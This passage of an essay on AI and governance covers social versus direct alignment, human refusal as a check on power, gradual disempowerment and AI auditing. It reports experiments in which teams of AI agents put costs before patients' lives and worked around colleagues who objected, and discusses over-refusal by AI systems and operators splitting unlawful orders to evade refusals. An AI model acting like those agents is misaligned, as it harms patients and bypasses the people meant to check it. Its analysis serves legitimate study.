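The bank's executives might well have preferred the team's proposal to the single agent's. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes between direct and social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effect on anyone else, and social alignment if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The team was arguably closer to direct alignment than the single agent was, and further from social alignment. Shen and colleagues called the team less aligned because they compared it with the developer's principles, which the bank had never agreed to.

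Korinek and Balwit give an example of each kind of failure. Ted wants a fair system for screening job applicants, so he leaves race out of the data. The system learns to infer race from names and addresses, and discriminates anyway. Direct alignment failed because the system didn't do what Ted wanted. Mark wants people to spend more time on his social network, and his recommendation system achieves this but also makes politics more polarised. When Mark finds out, he changes nothing. His system has direct alignment, but it harms everyone who lives with the polarisation.

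Better engineering could help Ted but not the people Mark harms, because Mark's system already does what he wants. Korinek and Balwit therefore expect social alignment to depend on laws, norms and other outside pressure on operators. They also regard perfect social alignment as an unattainable ideal, since no society can rank every possible outcome. But a society can agree on some comparisons, and developers can use those. For example, few people would want a hospital to save money by sending home patients with sepsis, even if they disagreed about how much the hospital should spend.

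Much alignment research aims at direct alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its operator wants. A tax office could use this research to get an AI auditor that reliably does what the head of the office asks. If she asks it to examine only journalists who have criticised the government, a more reliable auditor makes things worse.

### What stops leaders from representing their members

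In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch ranked areas of AI research by how much they might help humanity survive. He argued that aligning one AI system with one person or institution would not be enough. In the discussion that followed, Paul Christiano asked whether anything would prevent firms and governments from using ordinary alignment methods to represent their shareholders and constituents. A company could instruct an aligned system to serve its shareholders, just as it instructs its managers. Christiano also asked why a group that gained far more power than everyone else would want to use a method that made it share that power.

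The researcher whose comment had prompted these questions raised practical difficulties in reply. If a country relied on a few AI systems, anyone who took control of how people instruct them would have enormous power. Someone would also have to work out how to combine the wishes of millions of people, and a powerful system could magnify the faults of whatever method they chose. Christiano still thought that an AI system running such a method was unlikely to replace the state, and probably should not.

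His question exposes a weakness in many hopes for AI-assisted governance. A city council that wants to represent its residents can already consult them and use ordinary AI tools to do what they ask, while a council that doesn't has no reason to adopt better tools. A lot therefore depends on what makes leaders care about the people they govern, and AI could change that too.

### People who can refuse, leak or strike

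Elections and courts give leaders reasons to behave well, and so does needing other people to carry out their decisions. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) calls this dependence an implicit guardrail. Employees may refuse an illegal task, and those who go along with it may later tell the public. Most soldiers would never fire on civilians, which makes it harder for a commander to seize power. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, for instance, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

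A simple calculation shows how automation could weaken this protection. Suppose an illegal scheme needs the help of 100 officials, and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing or leaking. The chance that all of them cooperate is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If AI systems that never object take over most of the work and the scheme needs only ten officials, the chance rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent.

The calculation probably makes large organisations look better than they are, because people don't decide independently. Leaders choose loyal staff for sensitive work, and most employees look to their colleagues before they object. For years, staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts without customers' permission, millions in total. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing's Tiananmen Square, but other commanders carried out the order. Human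 refusal is an unreliable safeguard, but the other safeguards often depend on it. A court that rules against a president, for example, needs officials who will obey the court.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from single institutions to whole societies. It describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI system trying to take over. Kulveit also started the work on hierarchical agency.

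It starts from the observation that economies and states serve people fairly well at present, for two reasons. People control them explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy. Economies and states also depend on human work, which keeps them serving people even when nobody intends it. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. Companies therefore need people both as workers and as customers.

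Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode this dependence. If AI systems make faster and better decisions, a company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't. Workers and employers will also invest less in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes people easier to replace. A union has little leverage over a company that can run without its members. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages.

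These changes could reinforce each other. As AI companies grew richer, they could lobby for weaker rules, which would let them replace more people. In the milder outcome, people still get richer but have less and less say over the economy. In the worst, they can no longer afford land and energy because AI systems can use both more profitably. The paper warns that this could end in human extinction and says nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it.

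The step about strikes is well supported by history. The British government outlasted the miners' strike of 1984–85 partly because it had stockpiled coal and could do without the miners for a year. Whether voting would also lose its force is less clear. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments protect their pensions because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and human officials count their votes. No country has yet reached the point where hardly anyone's work is needed, so the outcome is unknown.

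Christiano's question applies here too. If every citizen had an AI system that loyally served her interests, it could presumably warn her that she was losing influence and help her resist. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because any company or country that held back would fall behind its rivals. The ten countries that would all gain from cutting pollution, but each prefer to leave it to the others, face the same kind of problem. Agreements between countries sometimes overcome it, but a loyal AI adviser wouldn't be enough for one country to solve it alone.

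### Giving AI to auditors and citizens

Legislatures, courts and citizens would have AI too. Fisher wants legislatures and courts to use it to oversee much more of what the executive does, with people still in charge. A parliamentary committee with six staff can't read 40,000 government contracts a year, but an AI system could read them all and pick out 200 for the staff to examine. Citizens could use similar systems to appeal against a benefit decision or find out how a road budget was spent.

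Automation would also give auditors some powers institutions have always lacked. An inspector could rerun 1,000 of an AI caseworker's old decisions in an afternoon, changing only the applicants' names, to measure discrimination directly. She could also read the instructions the ministry gave the system, whereas a minister can hint to a human official without leaving a record. Alignment methods that don't work on human officials might therefore work on the AI systems that replace them.

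All this depends on access, because a committee's AI system can read only the contracts it receives, and the ministry could withhold embarrassing ones. The ministry could also run the committee's model on its contracts first and rewrite any that the model flagged. A legislature would be in a stronger position if it let agencies use an AI caseworker only when independent auditors could copy it, test it and read its records. It would have to pass that law while agencies still needed its approval to automate.

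### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

Developers could also try to build the refusal into the AI system itself. Experiments by Shen and colleagues show this is possible to some extent. In the sepsis task, single agents refused to discharge patients in life-threatening ways even when their instructions allowed them to ignore ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents refused more often when the researchers explicitly told them to ignore ethics than when the conflict was only implied.

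The same experiments show how an operator could get around a refusal. Teams of agents were more willing than single agents to put costs before patients, and the consultancy's agents worked around colleagues who objected, without anyone telling them to. A minister could divide an unlawful order into harmless-looking parts so that no system has enough information to recognise it as unlawful. One system could compile a list of names, another find the addresses and a third schedule the visits.

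Mistaken refusals are another problem. Suppose an agency gives its AI systems a million orders a year, of which ten are unlawful. If the systems refuse all ten but also misjudge one in every 1,000 lawful orders, they will refuse about 1,000 lawful orders a year. About 99 percent of refusals would then be mistakes, and someone would have to review the refusals. If the head of the agency reviews them, she can overrule the ten correct ones. An independent inspector or a court would be safer, though slower in an emergency.

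Copies of one system also tend to refuse together. If they all recognise an order as unlawful, the scheme stops, which no group of human officials could guarantee, but if none of them do, it goes ahead without objection. The developer who trains the system therefore has a kind of veto over the government, and voters may reasonably ask who gave a private company that power. Großmann also mentions work arguing that alignment methods can serve censorship and manipulation, since training that teaches a system to refuse a government's unlawful orders could also teach it to refuse requests from the government's critics.

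Some countries already have a rule that a legislature could adapt. German law, for example, forbids soldiers to obey an order if doing so would be a crime. A legislature could require the same of AI systems in the army and the police, and have a court approve the tests for compliance. It would also have to stop the government from replacing a system that refuses such orders with one that obeys them, much as many constitutions stop a president from dismissing judges who rule against him.
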